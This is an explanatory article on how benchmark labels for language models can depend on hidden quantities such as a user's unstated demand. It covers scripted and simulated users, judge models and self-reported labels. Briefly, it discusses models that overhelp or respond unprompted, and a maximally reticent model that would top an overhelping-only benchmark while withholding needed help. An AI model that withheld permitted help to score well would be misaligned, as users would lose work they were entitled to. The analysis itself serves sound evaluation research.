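# Validity of Benchmark Labels That Depend on Hidden Quantities

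## What it means for a label to depend on something hidden

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring a system's responses. For language models, an item is usually a prompt, and a program, a person or another model compares the output with a reference label, which is the answer counted as correct. Developers, buyers and regulators then treat the total score as a summary of what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

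Some reference labels are harder to get right than others. Anyone can check whether a model multiplied two numbers correctly, but it is harder to check whether it gave someone more help than they wanted, because what they wanted was in their head and may have left no trace in the conversation. A hidden quantity is a property that affects the correct label but that nobody observes directly. Statisticians call this a latent variable. The hidden value is the value a benchmark assigns to that quantity for one item.

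### Three kinds of label

The simplest labels come from applying a rule to the text. For example, an answer to a problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, is marked correct if the model's final number matches the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score.

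Other labels depend on what the text means. For example, searching for the word "sorry" is not a reliable way to tell whether a reply apologises, because the search misses "that was my mistake" and catches "sorry, which file?". A person can decide, and so can a semantic judge, which is a language model that labels text by its meaning. Bean and colleagues found model judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks they sampled, but their sample ends in 2024 and the share has probably grown. Two readers may still disagree about a borderline apology, but both can see everything relevant to the label.

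Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, labelled help in this way. They had language models and human volunteers teach a simulated student working on brain teasers, and sorted each teacher's message by how much of the solution it gave away. When the teachers had to watch the student's reasoning unfold, the models revealed the full solution in 14.2% of their messages and the humans in 5.4%. Anyone with the puzzle, its solution and the message can check such a label. The "over" in the title is based on the comparison with human teachers, and the set-up does not specify how much help the student wanted.

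A label depends on a hidden quantity if two items with exactly the same text could have different correct labels. For example, whether a message gave more help than the student wanted depends on what the student wanted, which can't be determined from the message alone. An answer key is also outside the text, but the answers in it need not depend on anything hidden. The answer to an arithmetic problem follows from the problem, and the capital of Peru is the same whoever asks.

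The scoring method does not reliably show whether a label depends on something hidden. *PASK* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help unprompted, includes a test in which a model receives a fragment of a user's speech and a user profile, and must decide whether the user needs help and what kind. A program could compare the yes-or-no part with the answer key as mechanically as it compares numbers in GSM8K, but the key records a need that the user did not state.

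### One message, two users

Suppose a user pastes an error message into a coding assistant and types nothing else, and the assistant rewrites the whole file. Suppose also that help is rated from 1 to 4, where 1 is a hint about where to look, 2 is an explanation of the fault, 3 is the corrected lines and 4 is the finished file. The reply's help level is s = 4.

User A wanted a hint, because she is learning the language and meant to fix the fault herself. User B wanted the finished file. User demand, d, is the outcome and the amount of help that a user wants from an assistant, with d = 1 for A and d = 4 for B. *Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) defines a demand as the outcome a user wants the assistant to achieve, along with the objects, constraints and trigger conditions that bear on the response. The definition of d lists the amount of help separately because A and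 B both want the error gone and differ only in how much of the work they want the assistant to do.

The mismatch is m = s − d, and the label is "overhelps" when m is at least 2. For A the mismatch is 4 − 1 = 3, so the reply overhelps. For B it is 4 − 4 = 0, so the reply does not. The correct labels are opposite even though the message and the reply are identical in both cases.

The threshold of 2 forgives a mismatch of one step. Working through every combination gives the following.

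| Help level of the reply | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | no (m = 0) | no (m = −1) | no (m = −2) | no (m = −3) |
| s = 2 | no (m = 1) | no (m = 0) | no (m = −1) | no (m = −2) |
| s = 3 | overhelps (m = 2) | no (m = 1) | no (m = 0) | no (m = −1) |
| s = 4 | overhelps (m = 3) | overhelps (m = 2) | no (m = 1) | no (m = 0) |

The demand makes no difference in the top two rows, because a reply at level 1 or 2 cannot overhelp anyone. Only replies at level 3 or 4 have labels that depend on d. So dependence on a hidden quantity can vary from item to item within one benchmark. If most of the replies in a benchmark were brief, its author could assign most of the demands at random and the labels would barely change.

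The example is invented, but the difference between A and B is realistic. In *HelpCoach* (2026), a study of a tool that coaches people in asking an AI for help, one participant remarked, "Sometimes I just want a quick syntax question answered rather than a hint", while others valued the push towards small hints. The word "sometimes" implies that even a good description of a person would not be enough to determine what that person wants from the next reply. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) includes a coding scheme for students' conversations with AI tutors that makes a similar distinction between students who want to understand an error and students whose attitude is "fix it for me".

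### Who sees the hidden value

The general form of such a label is

Y = g(X, Z),

where Y is the label, X the visible text (here the user's message and the assistant's reply), Z the hidden quantity and g the rule that combines them. In the example, a reader gets s from X, Z is the demand d, and g returns "overhelps" when s − d is at least 2. For a matched number or an apology Z drops out and Y = g(X). Somebody still has to read s off the reply, so the "overhelps" label has a semantic reading inside it and can go wrong there too, quite apart from any error about d.

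A good deal hangs on who knows Z. The assistant normally doesn't: it has the error message and must write something. If it rewrites the file for A, the label correctly records a mismatch, but it is weak evidence of carelessness, given that the same reply to the same message suited B. (An assistant could ask, of course, and a benchmark that allows only one reply rules that out.)

A blind judge labels the reply after reading only the message and the reply, while an informed judge also receives the material on which the correct label depends, here the value of d. When a blind judge disagrees with the reference label, it may have understood the reply and lacked only the value of d. Better reading would not raise its expected accuracy above the accuracy ceiling, which is the best expected accuracy possible with the evidence shown.

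Whether the benchmark's author knows d depends on where the conversations came from. If she scripted user A, she knows that d = 1 because she wrote it down. If she collected real conversations, she has to ask the users or estimate d. Z in the formula is then an estimate of Z, and any error in it carries over to the published label.

Teo and colleagues showed how much a helper's behaviour can change with access to a hidden fact, in this case whether a student would reach the right answer unaided. In their Standard condition, the teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in at any point. In the Oracle condition, the teacher first received the complete reasoning, the final answer and the verdict on it. Across mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, model teachers intervened in 90% of Standard episodes and 54% of Oracle ones. When the student would have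 succeeded alone, two of the four models stepped in at least 98% of the time in the Standard condition, while the rate across models was below 3% in the Oracle condition. Evidently, the models gave unnecessary help in the Standard condition partly because they could not know whether the student would succeed. The Standard results alone therefore don't show that the models are unable to tell when help is unnecessary. It is hard to say how much the lack of information contributed, because the Oracle teacher received the whole chain of reasoning as well as the verdict, and because the Standard models could have waited for more text and mostly chose not to.

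On the six brain teasers that the student would have solved alone, the human teachers stepped in 37% of the time without the extra information and 40% of the time with it. Some of them used the message to praise the student or to point out a flawed step on the way to a correct answer, so they cared about more than whether the student would succeed. A benchmark's author has to choose which hidden quantity Z stands for, even though the formula treats it as given, and a different choice yields different labels for the same text.

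### Hidden in the user, hidden in the model

Most of the vocabulary for discussing unobservable quantities comes from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Cheerfulness is one of their examples. In a benchmark, the construct is the theoretical property that its author sets out to measure.

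Their example shows why a construct needs more than one piece of evidence. Suppose that scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. An investigator chooses between these interpretations by working out what else should be true under each. If high scorers also strike their friends as tense, and scores are unrelated to vocational aims, anxiety is the better interpretation. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence of this kind supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct.

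Reliability, a different and less demanding property than validity, is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. Two nurses who measure the same adult's head with a tape will get nearly the same figure, today and next month. But head size is not a valid measure of intelligence, and measuring it more carefully won't make it one.

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning people attach to scores, not of the test itself. Michael Kane developed a related view, in which validation is an explicit argument from score to claim. For the coding assistant, this means that "This reply has help level 4" may accurately measure how much help the reply contains without being a good measure of whether the user got too much. Messick also described construct-irrelevant variance, which is differences in scores that recur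 reliably but come from something other than the construct. Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal this error. A judge that flags every rewritten file as overhelping will flag B's file every time, whether or not B got too much help.

Researchers who applied these ideas to language models mostly put the model in the place of the person being tested. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, treat the model as the test subject, its capability as the construct, and the benchmark as the test. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise give a perceived AI capability as their example of a construct. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* describes a coding benchmark with very stable scores whose items came from a popular tutorial site. The top models were the ones trained on that site,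 so the scores reflect memory and don't support the claim that these models can code.

The labels in that story are right, since every solution that passed was correct. The mistake is in inferring the ability from the total. In the error message example, the labels themselves can be wrong. Each item has its own hidden d, which determines its label, and the total over many items should reveal the model's ability or tendency. If the author records B's demand as 1 by mistake, B's label flips and the model's total changes, even though the model is the same.

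Most writing on benchmark validity concerns the model's hidden ability, and its methods tend to take the labels as given. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks of the same concept often rank the models differently. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, are closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. This is valuable evidence about what a total score means, but the study's question required scoring every output by the metric in the benchmark's original paper, so an error in a hidden value would have carried into the rankings. Jiang and colleagues come closer to the issue when they list quirks of the answer key among the possible sources of construct-irrelevant variance.

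User demand is an attribute of a person, so it fits the 1955 definition better than a model's reasoning ability does. Cronbach and Meehl's warning about definitions also applies to it. They wrote that if one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second researcher the test works will convince the first that it fails. "Too much help" can likewise mean more than the user wanted, more than a human teacher would have given, or more than is good for learning. User B's finished file might pass under the first definition and fail under the other two.

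Cronbach and Meehl also discuss a test that involves both kinds of hidden quantity. Psychologists had measured "empathy" by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. Each prediction was scored against the person's actual answer, and the total was supposed to measure an ability of the judge. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affected the judge's perception of anyone, so a high score didn't prove that the judge was good at reading a particular person.

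The coding assistant could do well in the same way on a benchmark that counts only overhelping. As the table shows, it never overhelps if it never goes above s = 2, so it would earn a perfect score without working out what any user wanted, and B would be left without his file. Such a benchmark would rank the most reticent model first. Some models do seem to have fixed habits of roughly this sort. *PASK* reports that many models are good at helping or at staying silent, but not at both, and Chen and colleagues found that 11 of 14 models responded to more than half of the scenes in which nobody was asking the assistant for anything.

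## Hidden values set in advance by a script or a simulated user

An author who scripts her users sets the hidden value d herself, so she doesn't have to ask them what they want. For example, she picks d = 1 for user A, has a person or a language model write A's message, collects the assistant's reply, and computes the label from d and the reply's help level. The method is cheap and repeatable, and it gives her as many users of each kind as she likes. It also seems to settle the hidden value, because she can hardly be wrong about a number she chose.

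The message may not reflect the value chosen in advance. Suppose a language model playing the user receives the instruction "you are learning to program and want only a hint" and writes, "This keeps crashing and I have to hand it in tonight, can you fix it?" The assistant returns the finished file, so s = 4. The rule still uses d = 1, so it computes a mismatch of 3 and outputs "overhelps". That label is correct for the instruction but wrong for the message, because the assistant did what the message asked.

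Whether this drift changes the label depends on its size and on the reply. If the message sounds like someone who wants an explanation (d = 2) instead of a hint, a finished file (s = 4) still overhelps, because 4 − 2 = 2. But a reply with the corrected lines (s = 3) overhelps only under the scripted value, not under the one the message suggests. The message might also suggest no particular value. A bare error message fits d = 1 as well as d = 4, so the label then depends on an intention recorded only in the author's notes.

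### Writing and checking the scenes in ODU-Bench

ODU-Bench, which Chen and colleagues built around their definition of a demand, shows how much work it takes to keep a finished item consistent with its scripted value. The benchmark has 2,078 short scenes, of which 1,347 have sound and picture and 731 have sound only. In 1,631 scenes a user wants something from the assistant, and in 447 nobody does. The tested model must decide whether each scene contains a demand. If it does, the model must also state what the user wants, the context needed to understand it, the timing, the exact words and a rough description of the speaker.

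Each scene starts from an everyday setting, such as looking after office plants, and a kind of difficulty, such as a request that depends on a visible object or an earlier turn. A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, then usually sets the demand and the decisive evidence, builds the earlier events around them, and writes the user's words last. For a scene with no demand, it starts from the reason an apparent request doesn't count, such as the voice coming from a television or the speaker talking to a friend.

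Chen and colleagues check scripts in two ways. In the first check, a reviewing model reads the whole script and checks that the evidence in it supports the intended demand. In the second, a model sees only the user's words. If a scene should depend on context and the model recovers the full demand from the words alone, Chen and colleagues reject the script. They also reject no-demand scripts whose wording makes it obvious that nobody is asking for anything. In the remaining scripts, the scene should make clear whether there is a demand and what it is, while the words alone should not. Chen and colleagues say that these checks apply only to the script. The finished video can reveal more or less about the demand than the script did.

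Of the scenes, 1,801 are synthetic, and 30 paid actors performed the other 277 using the scripts as guides. Both kinds of scene can depart from the script, so the annotations were rebuilt from the finished recordings. Speech recognition supplied the words and their timing, and other models described the visuals and sound. The pipeline used this information to draft an annotation without the script's intended answer, then compared the draft with the script. It turned significant disagreements into questions, which a model answered by inspecting the recording. Human reviewers then checked every field and kept a synthetic scene only if all its fields passed. Experts corrected the errors in the acted scenes.

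This is a sensible response to the problem, and it makes the reference label partly an annotator's inference from the finished scene rather than just a copy of the value chosen at the start. That inference still depends in part on the script, because the pipeline used the script to settle disagreements and the reviewers' form showed the proposed demand beside the video. It is easier to agree that a gesture means "this one" after reading that it does. A harder test would have people watch the scene, write down the demand without help, and then compare their answers with the script.

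The acted scenes add real voices, accents and rooms, but they also lack real demands, because an actor who asks the assistant to silence a phone doesn't need it silenced.

### What the tested models recovered

Chen and colleagues break each reference demand into key points, which are single facts whose omission could change the right response. A semantic judge, Qwen3.6-Flash, reads the tested model's account of the intent and context and decides which key points it covers. Under its lenient instructions, the judge should accept paraphrases, more general wording, and most doubtful cases, but it should reject a key point about a distinctive object or action that the account neither mentions nor reasonably implies.

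In one scene a phone chimes and the user says, "Hey, agent, mute that sound." The key points are that the user wants the notification sound muted, that the sound is the chime from a nearby device, and that its source is the smartphone held in a hand at the bottom of the frame. The model Seed 2.0 Lite answered that the user wanted to mute the notification sound from his mobile phone. It got two points out of three because it left out the hand and the position. That omission seems unlikely to change what an assistant should do, so a missed key point does not always mean that the model misunderstood the demand.

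The results below cover 1,060 scenes with sound and picture. GPT-5.4 received only a transcript of the speech and the assistant's earlier replies.

| System | Spoken request | All other context | Visual | Audio | Dialogue history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 44.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 83.6% | 48.9% | 47.3% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 76.0% | 52.8% | 54.7% | 46.5% | 62.3% |
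| GPT-5.4, transcript only | 78.9% | 33.0% | 20.3% | 33.6% | 58.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score on scenes with sound and picture, but the other two models that could see and hear recovered more of the context. Gemini had a gap of 38.2 percentage points between the request and everything else. This gap is far too large to come from the choice of scenes, since resampling them gave a range of 35.4 to 41.1. All four systems had a gap in the same direction. GPT-5.4 recovered a fifth of the visual points without seeing anything, probably using clues in the transcript.

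On the scenes with no demand, 11 of 14 models responded more than half the time in the sound-only part, and 10 of 12 did with pictures. The sound-only rates ranged from 16.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 97.5% for video-SALMONN 2+. Models did worst when the request came from a recording or a bystander, or when the user was speaking to someone else. In one scene, a woman makes eye contact with her companion and asks them to look up a data analyst's typical day, and all three models in the error analysis acted on the request. These rates are high partly by design, because the generator drew evenly from the reasons why a request might not count and the screening removed the easy cases. They therefore don't measure how often an assistant would interrupt an ordinary evening at home.

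The judge's reliability matters because key points carry 60% of the overall score. Chen and colleagues tested the judge alongside two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4. They first gave each model the reference annotations and asked whether these covered the key points derived from them. Each model found at least 99.6% of the 3,956 points. Chen and colleagues call this recoverability, but it shows only that the key points match the written annotations, not that a viewer could recover the demand from the scene.

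They then had the three judges score the same stored answers from three models. Every judge ranked Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus first, Seed 2.0 Lite second and Gemini 3.1 Pro third, but the top two were only 1.5 points apart under the original judge and 0.3 under GPT-5.4. Replacing the original judge with GPT-5.4 lowered the three scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points, more than the gap between neighbouring models. Chen and colleagues do not report comparing these verdicts with a person's, so an error shared by all three judges would go undetected.

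Chen and colleagues compared acted and synthetic scenes in Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.4 points higher overall on the acted scenes and Seed 2.0 Lite scored 0.1 points higher, while Qwen3-Omni-Think scored 7.6 points lower. The synthetic recordings therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for acted ones, at least for the leading models, though both kinds come from the same scripts.

In the other experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 200 scenes with and without the reference demand in its input, and people compared the replies without knowing which was which. They called 80 pairs a tie and preferred the reply with the demand in 103 of the other 120. This is decent evidence that outside readers mostly find the reference demands plausible, but it can't show that a user in that position would have agreed.

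### Users that answer back

A fixed script is enough when the assistant gets only one reply. If the assistant can ask questions, such as "do you want a hint or the whole fix?", the author can't foresee them all, so a user simulator answers them. The simulator is usually a language model with private instructions about the user's goal, the constraints and what to reveal when. The tested assistant sees only the simulator's messages. It can learn d by asking, but the simulator has to be consistent with d in every message, so there are more places where the text can deviate from the chosen value.

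*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026) checks the simulated user as well as the assistant. In its 258 scenarios, an assistant receives images and must carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. GPT-5.4 plays the user, sometimes with instructions to change its goal halfway or misdescribe something in a picture. A program compares the final state of the apps with the state the scenario specifies, and a language-model judge decides whether the assistant did everything correctly. A separate User Judge decides whether the simulated user behaved coherently.

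The User Judge agreed with human labels 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because simulator failures were rare, so a judge that passed every user would also agree with people most of the time. Agreement was lower after Ma and colleagues corrected for chance.

Ma and colleagues also found that the simulated user did better with better assistants. Across 18 runs, the success rates of the two correlated at r = 0.81. They think that assistants which loop or ignore questions cause the simulated user to make mistakes. The causation could also run the other way, since a user who garbles the task will make a good assistant fail. But their explanation more likely accounts for differences between assistants, because all of them faced the same simulator. If they are right, how well the text expresses the hidden value depends partly on the assistant being tested.

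When Ma and colleagues removed the scenarios in which the simulated user had failed, the ranking of models stayed the same. This supports the ranking, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the scores, because the removed scenarios include those in which the assistant caused the failure.

The simulated user fails the coherence check more often in a smaller set of 50 scenarios, where the user's criterion for choosing is private and the assistant must draw a screen of options for the user to click on. It passed in 68% of scenarios with Claude 4.5 Opus as the assistant and in only 34% with GPT-5.4. The assistants' success rates ranged from 2% to 26%. Ma and colleagues mainly blame the broken screens that the assistants produced. This is plausible, but the simulated user failed so often that it is hard to say how much of the low scores reflects the assistants' ability.

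### Testing whether simulators behave like users

A simulated user can be coherent while pursuing a goal that differs from the recorded one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing tests of simulators would detect this. They took real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on tasks such as web apps and documents, extracted a profile of each user, and had a simulator replay the session with a new agent. Because the new agent acts differently, the original transcript can't supply the right next message. The simulator has to respond to the new work while keeping the user's goal and constraints.

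They then planted ten failures by changing the simulator's set-up. One replaced the user's goal with a plausible alternative, another deleted the hard requirements, and a third told the simulator to approve broken work. A fourth had the simulator state in its opening messages the requirements that the real user had brought up later, which left the agent little to discover. Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as detected if at least one measure in a test suite reliably scored the faulty replays below the normal ones. Suites adapted from three earlier studies detected six, five and six of the ten. All three missed a simulator that favoured one agent over the others, and their combined scores were higher for simulators that approved broken work.

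Zhou and colleagues' proposed suite detected all ten failures. It checks whether simulated users rank agents as a reference ranking does, whether they resemble real users as a group, and whether each replay preserves the individual user's goal, constraints and manner. The same team designed the suite and the failures, so the perfect result is less impressive than it would be if someone else had chosen the failures. On 351 real sessions, none of six simulators came first on all three checks, and the one that ranked agents best was not the one that best preserved individual users. Preserving the individual matters most for a label that depends on a hidden demand, because a simulator can closely match the average user and still pursue the wrong goal in a particular conversation.

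Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, draw a related distinction between fidelity, how closely the dialogue resembles human dialogue, and outcome calibration, whether agents succeed and fail with simulated users as they do with real ones. They used 483 episodes in which people played airline and retail customers on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. Their system, CUE, compresses a recorded session into a vector and decodes it into written instructions for behavior that any language model can follow. They report that CUE came closer than other persona-based simulators to the success rates and kinds of failure seen with people. The simulators with the most humanlike dialogue did not always reproduce these outcomes.

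Part of their study tests directly whether hidden instructions affect the text. They gave each simulator the vector from another user's session and measured how much its dialogue still resembled the original user's. A language-model judge rated the resemblance at 0.38 with the right vector and 0.21 with the wrong one. A second measure, based on writing style, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. So the instructions make a difference, though much of the resemblance remains with the wrong vector. The results on outcomes have a limitation, because in the replays CUE encodes the completed human session. Kantharuban and Mueller trained it to suppress information about the task and the outcome, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee its removal. Any trace of how the session ended would give a simulator an advantage in reproducing that ending.

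### Simulators that report what they feel

Some simulators also generate hidden values. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a private assessment of the assistant before each user message. Each assessment contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a verdict on whether the assistant followed instructions, and a reaction. A benchmark could use this rating as the user's satisfaction score without an outside judge.

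The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. The users had never recorded their private assessments, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 238,636 of them from the logs. It labelled 84.59% of the reactions neutral. On held-out conversations, the ratings of the largest trained simulator (27 billion parameters) correlated at 0.45 with Gemini's, compared with 0.42 for a model of the same size that was only prompted. Training helped the two smaller models criticise the assistant at more of the right moments, but the largest trained model did slightly worse at this than the prompted one (an F1 score of 69.9 against 72.4).

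All these figures measure agreement with one model's interpretation of the logs. Naous and colleagues also compared the simulators' ratings with those of real users, and report that their simulators came closer than prompted ones of the same size. This comparison is more valuable because a simulator could agree perfectly with Gemini and still repeat its mistakes about what users felt.

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combines a simulator of this kind with information about real people. Its 1,000 test items come from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, and each has a coarse user profile that includes age group, region, education and how freely the user gives feedback. At every turn the simulator writes the next message, rates four aspects of its experience from 1 to 5, and decides whether to leave.

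Hong and colleagues tested simulators by cutting off 150 real sessions partway, letting the simulator continue, and comparing its messages with what the user had actually written. Showing the simulator examples of real follow-up messages brought its wording closer to the user's for 11 of 12 underlying models, but did not make it react like the user. On each of three measures of feedback behaviour, the examples helped only three of the ten models with complete results, and the average got worse.

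Another problem was that the private ratings often didn't change. With a plain five-point scale, all four ratings stayed at their first value throughout the conversation in 8.2% to 82.0% of sessions, depending on the model. The share was 5.7% or less when Hong and colleagues described the behaviour that goes with each score and required evidence before the rating, but they tried the two versions on different models. A benchmark that used the unchanging ratings as labels would wrongly indicate that nothing in the conversation affected the user's satisfaction.

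When the ratings did change, they matched the simulator's behaviour. Goal progress averaged 4.05 on ordinary turns and 2.32 on turns where the simulator reacted negatively. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't validate the ratings, and they are right, because one model produced both the ratings and the reactions. Simulated users with a "silent" profile gave explicit feedback in 7.8% of sessions, and those with an "expressive" profile did so in more than 97%. The profile specifies how freely the user gives feedback, so the difference mainly shows that the simulator can follow instructions.

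Another part of *UXBench Pro* uses choices that real users made between two responses. A reward model trained to predict such choices picked the user's preferred response in 76.9% of 800 pairs without the profile and 81.9% with it. Ten human annotators, who didn't see the profiles, averaged 82.7%. The profile helped most where the responses differed in style (62.0% to 76.0%) and made no difference where the task was to recognise the user's current state or underlying need. A coarse profile therefore carries some information about what a person wants, but it falls well short of determining d, since users A and B could easily have the same age, education and region.

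### How certain is a value the author chose?

Annotators can't misjudge a scripted value, because they don't have to judge it. The benchmark's author knows exactly what value she put in the simulator's instructions. This is useful because she can run the same simulator with d = 1 and d = 4 and keep the rest of the instructions the same, which she could never do with two real people. When Zhou and colleagues planted their failures, they knew which replays had faulty instructions because they had written the instructions.

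Knowing the hidden value for certain does not guarantee that the text matches it. Chen and colleagues rebuilt their annotations, evidently because they didn't trust their scripts to describe the finished recordings. Ma and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a specification fails. Nearly a third of the 300 scenarios that passed their automated filtering needed repair or removal. Human reviewers, helped by a strong model that had access to the answers, corrected about 50 and threw out 42. Most of the corrections supplied something missing from the simulated apps, so these are not all cases of a user saying the wrong thing.

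Choosing a value also does not make it typical of real users. Even if every message expresses its scripted demand perfectly, the author has decided how many users want a hint and how many want the finished file. Suppose an assistant always returns the finished file. Even with every label correct, it overhelps 50% of the time if half of the scripted users are like A, who wants a hint, and the rest are like B, but only 10% of the time if one in ten is like A.

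Hong and colleagues encountered this with profiles of real users. Their reward model scored responses tailored to the profile higher in 45.2% of all comparisons. That share rose to about half when five groups of users were weighted equally, because the groups that disliked tailoring made up most of the sample. The right weighting can't be determined from a script alone, so its author would have to find out who uses the assistant and what they tend to want from it.

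## Hidden values inferred afterwards by people, models or formulas

Real conversations have realistic users but no record of what those users wanted. Suppose a benchmark author has a log in which a user pasted an error message and the coding assistant returned the finished file. To decide whether the reply overhelped, she needs the user's demand, d. She can ask the user, outside annotators or a language model, or she can calculate d from quantities that are easier to estimate.

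| Source of the hidden value | What it rests on | What the author has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own report | The user's knowledge or memory of the wish | The user remembers the wish and understands the question as the author meant it |
| Outside annotators | The text, sometimes with a description of the user | The user wanted what a reader would conclude from the text |
| A language model | Usually the same material as the annotators | The model's reading is right, and its errors don't all lean one way |
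| A formula | Estimates of other quantities | The estimates are right and the formula connects them correctly to the hidden value |

A first-party label comes from the person concerned, while a third-party label comes from an outside observer. A language model's labels are third-party, no matter how well it interprets text.

### Asking the user

User A, who wanted only a hint, can say so even if nothing in her message showed it. Someone reading the log could not tell, so a first-party label is usually the best evidence of demand, though it is not the demand itself.

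If the author asks A about the message a month later, A may have forgotten it and answer based on her general habits, which are a poor guide to a single occasion.

A's wishes can also change. She might want a hint at first, then see the finished file, notice how late it is, and be glad to have it. She would sincerely answer 1 if the author asked her before the reply and 4 if the author asked afterwards. The earlier answer seems the right basis for judging the assistant's choice, since the assistant couldn't respond to a wish that its own reply created. But asking beforehand may lead A to form a preference she would not otherwise have had.

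The wording of the question can also affect the answer. A might say yes to "Was this reply helpful?" because the code now runs, and no to "Did you want the assistant to do your work for you?" because a yes would sound lazy. It would be better to show her the four levels of help and ask which one she wanted when she sent the message.

### How well outsiders read an author's emotions

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared first-party and third-party emotion labels. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions in each, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Up to six other people, half of whom shared the poster's age group, gender and race, then labelled each post. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same screenshots of the posts.

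The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck. Let p_o be the share of items on which they agree. Let p_e be the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall rate of "yes" labels but handed them out at random. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose an author and an annotator each mark joy in 20 of 100 posts, and 11 of those posts are the same. They agree on these 11 and on the 71 that neither marked, so p_o = 0.82. Chance alone would give 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so κ = 0.14 / 0.32 = 0.44. The annotator missed nine of the author's 20 joyful posts, even though the two agreed on 82% of all posts.

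Li and colleagues took a majority vote among the people and another among the models, then calculated kappa between the two votes for each emotion. The values ranged from 0 to 0.45, so even the highest was about the same as the kappa in the example.

The models did better than the people on most emotions. They found half of the emotions that the authors had marked, compared with 29% for annotators who resembled the author and 24% for those who didn't, and their marks were about as likely to be right as the annotators' marks. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. Confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, explains only part of the poor agreement. When Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven, the models' average F1 score, which combines the share of emotions found with the share of marks that were right,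 rose only from 0.40 to 0.54.

Outsiders were much better at inferring an author's emotion labels when the wording was explicit. They did very well on posts that contained "happy" or "thank you", but badly on posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. In other cases, the author chose "neutral" for a post that sounded emotional.

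The labels that writers gave their own posts have some of the weaknesses of self-report. The posts could be up to a year old, so some writers were probably relying on memory or simply rereading their text as an outsider would. The paper also presents the labels as evidence about private states, but the survey question was about the emotions the post expressed, not those the writer had felt, and someone can feel miserable while writing a cheerful post.

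Two of the researchers checked the labels, with a third settling disagreements, and flagged 9.2% as impossible to justify from the post. They kept these labels in the analysis because a mismatch with the text doesn't prove that the author was wrong. This was the right decision, since removing every label that outsiders find puzzling would make outsiders look better at reading authors than they are.

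The study did not ask anyone what help they wanted, so its kappa values don't apply to demand. Someone who posts a picture of a dove may not be trying to tell readers how he feels, but someone writing to an assistant usually wants something and often says what it is. Choosing one of four levels of help is also easier than choosing any number of emotions from a list of 28. The study's warning about consensus still applies. The models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, yet their shared reading often differed from the author's. This risk is greatest when the text has few explicit cues, as with a bare error message.

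### Whose view the label records

Benchmarks of unprompted help need a hidden value for each moment when an assistant might step in, and the people who supply it differ considerably from one benchmark to another.

LatentNeeds-Bench, the test in *PASK*, contains 100 sessions of transcribed speech from work, learning and daily life. Each of the 3,936 turns has a yes-or-no label for whether the user needs help, and 41.9% are labelled yes. The underlying data came partly from consenting users and partly from the internet. People whom *PASK* describes as "the information owners or relevant domain participants" then corrected the annotated demands by deleting, adding and editing entries.

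An information owner is presumably the person whose session it was, so some of the labels are close to self-reports. A domain participant knows the setting, and their label is a third-party judgement. The results don't separate the two kinds of label. Both groups also started from an existing annotation, so they could easily approve a plausible need that nobody would have mentioned unprompted.

The user could not have reported some of the needs. *PASK* divides needs into requirements, such as looking something up, and insights, such as warning of a risk or pointing out a gap in the user's knowledge. A user who doesn't know about a gap can't say she wants to hear about it. For such turns, the label is a judgement about what would benefit her, which is a different hidden quantity from what she wants.

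If the tested model doesn't respond, the label alone determines the score for that turn. If it responds, GPT-5.2 judges the response after seeing the current turn and the annotation. It can accept the response, reject it or request more context, in which case it receives the whole dialogue and must decide. The whole dialogue helps when a response refers to something said earlier, but it can't show the judge what the user privately wanted, because it contains only the conversation.

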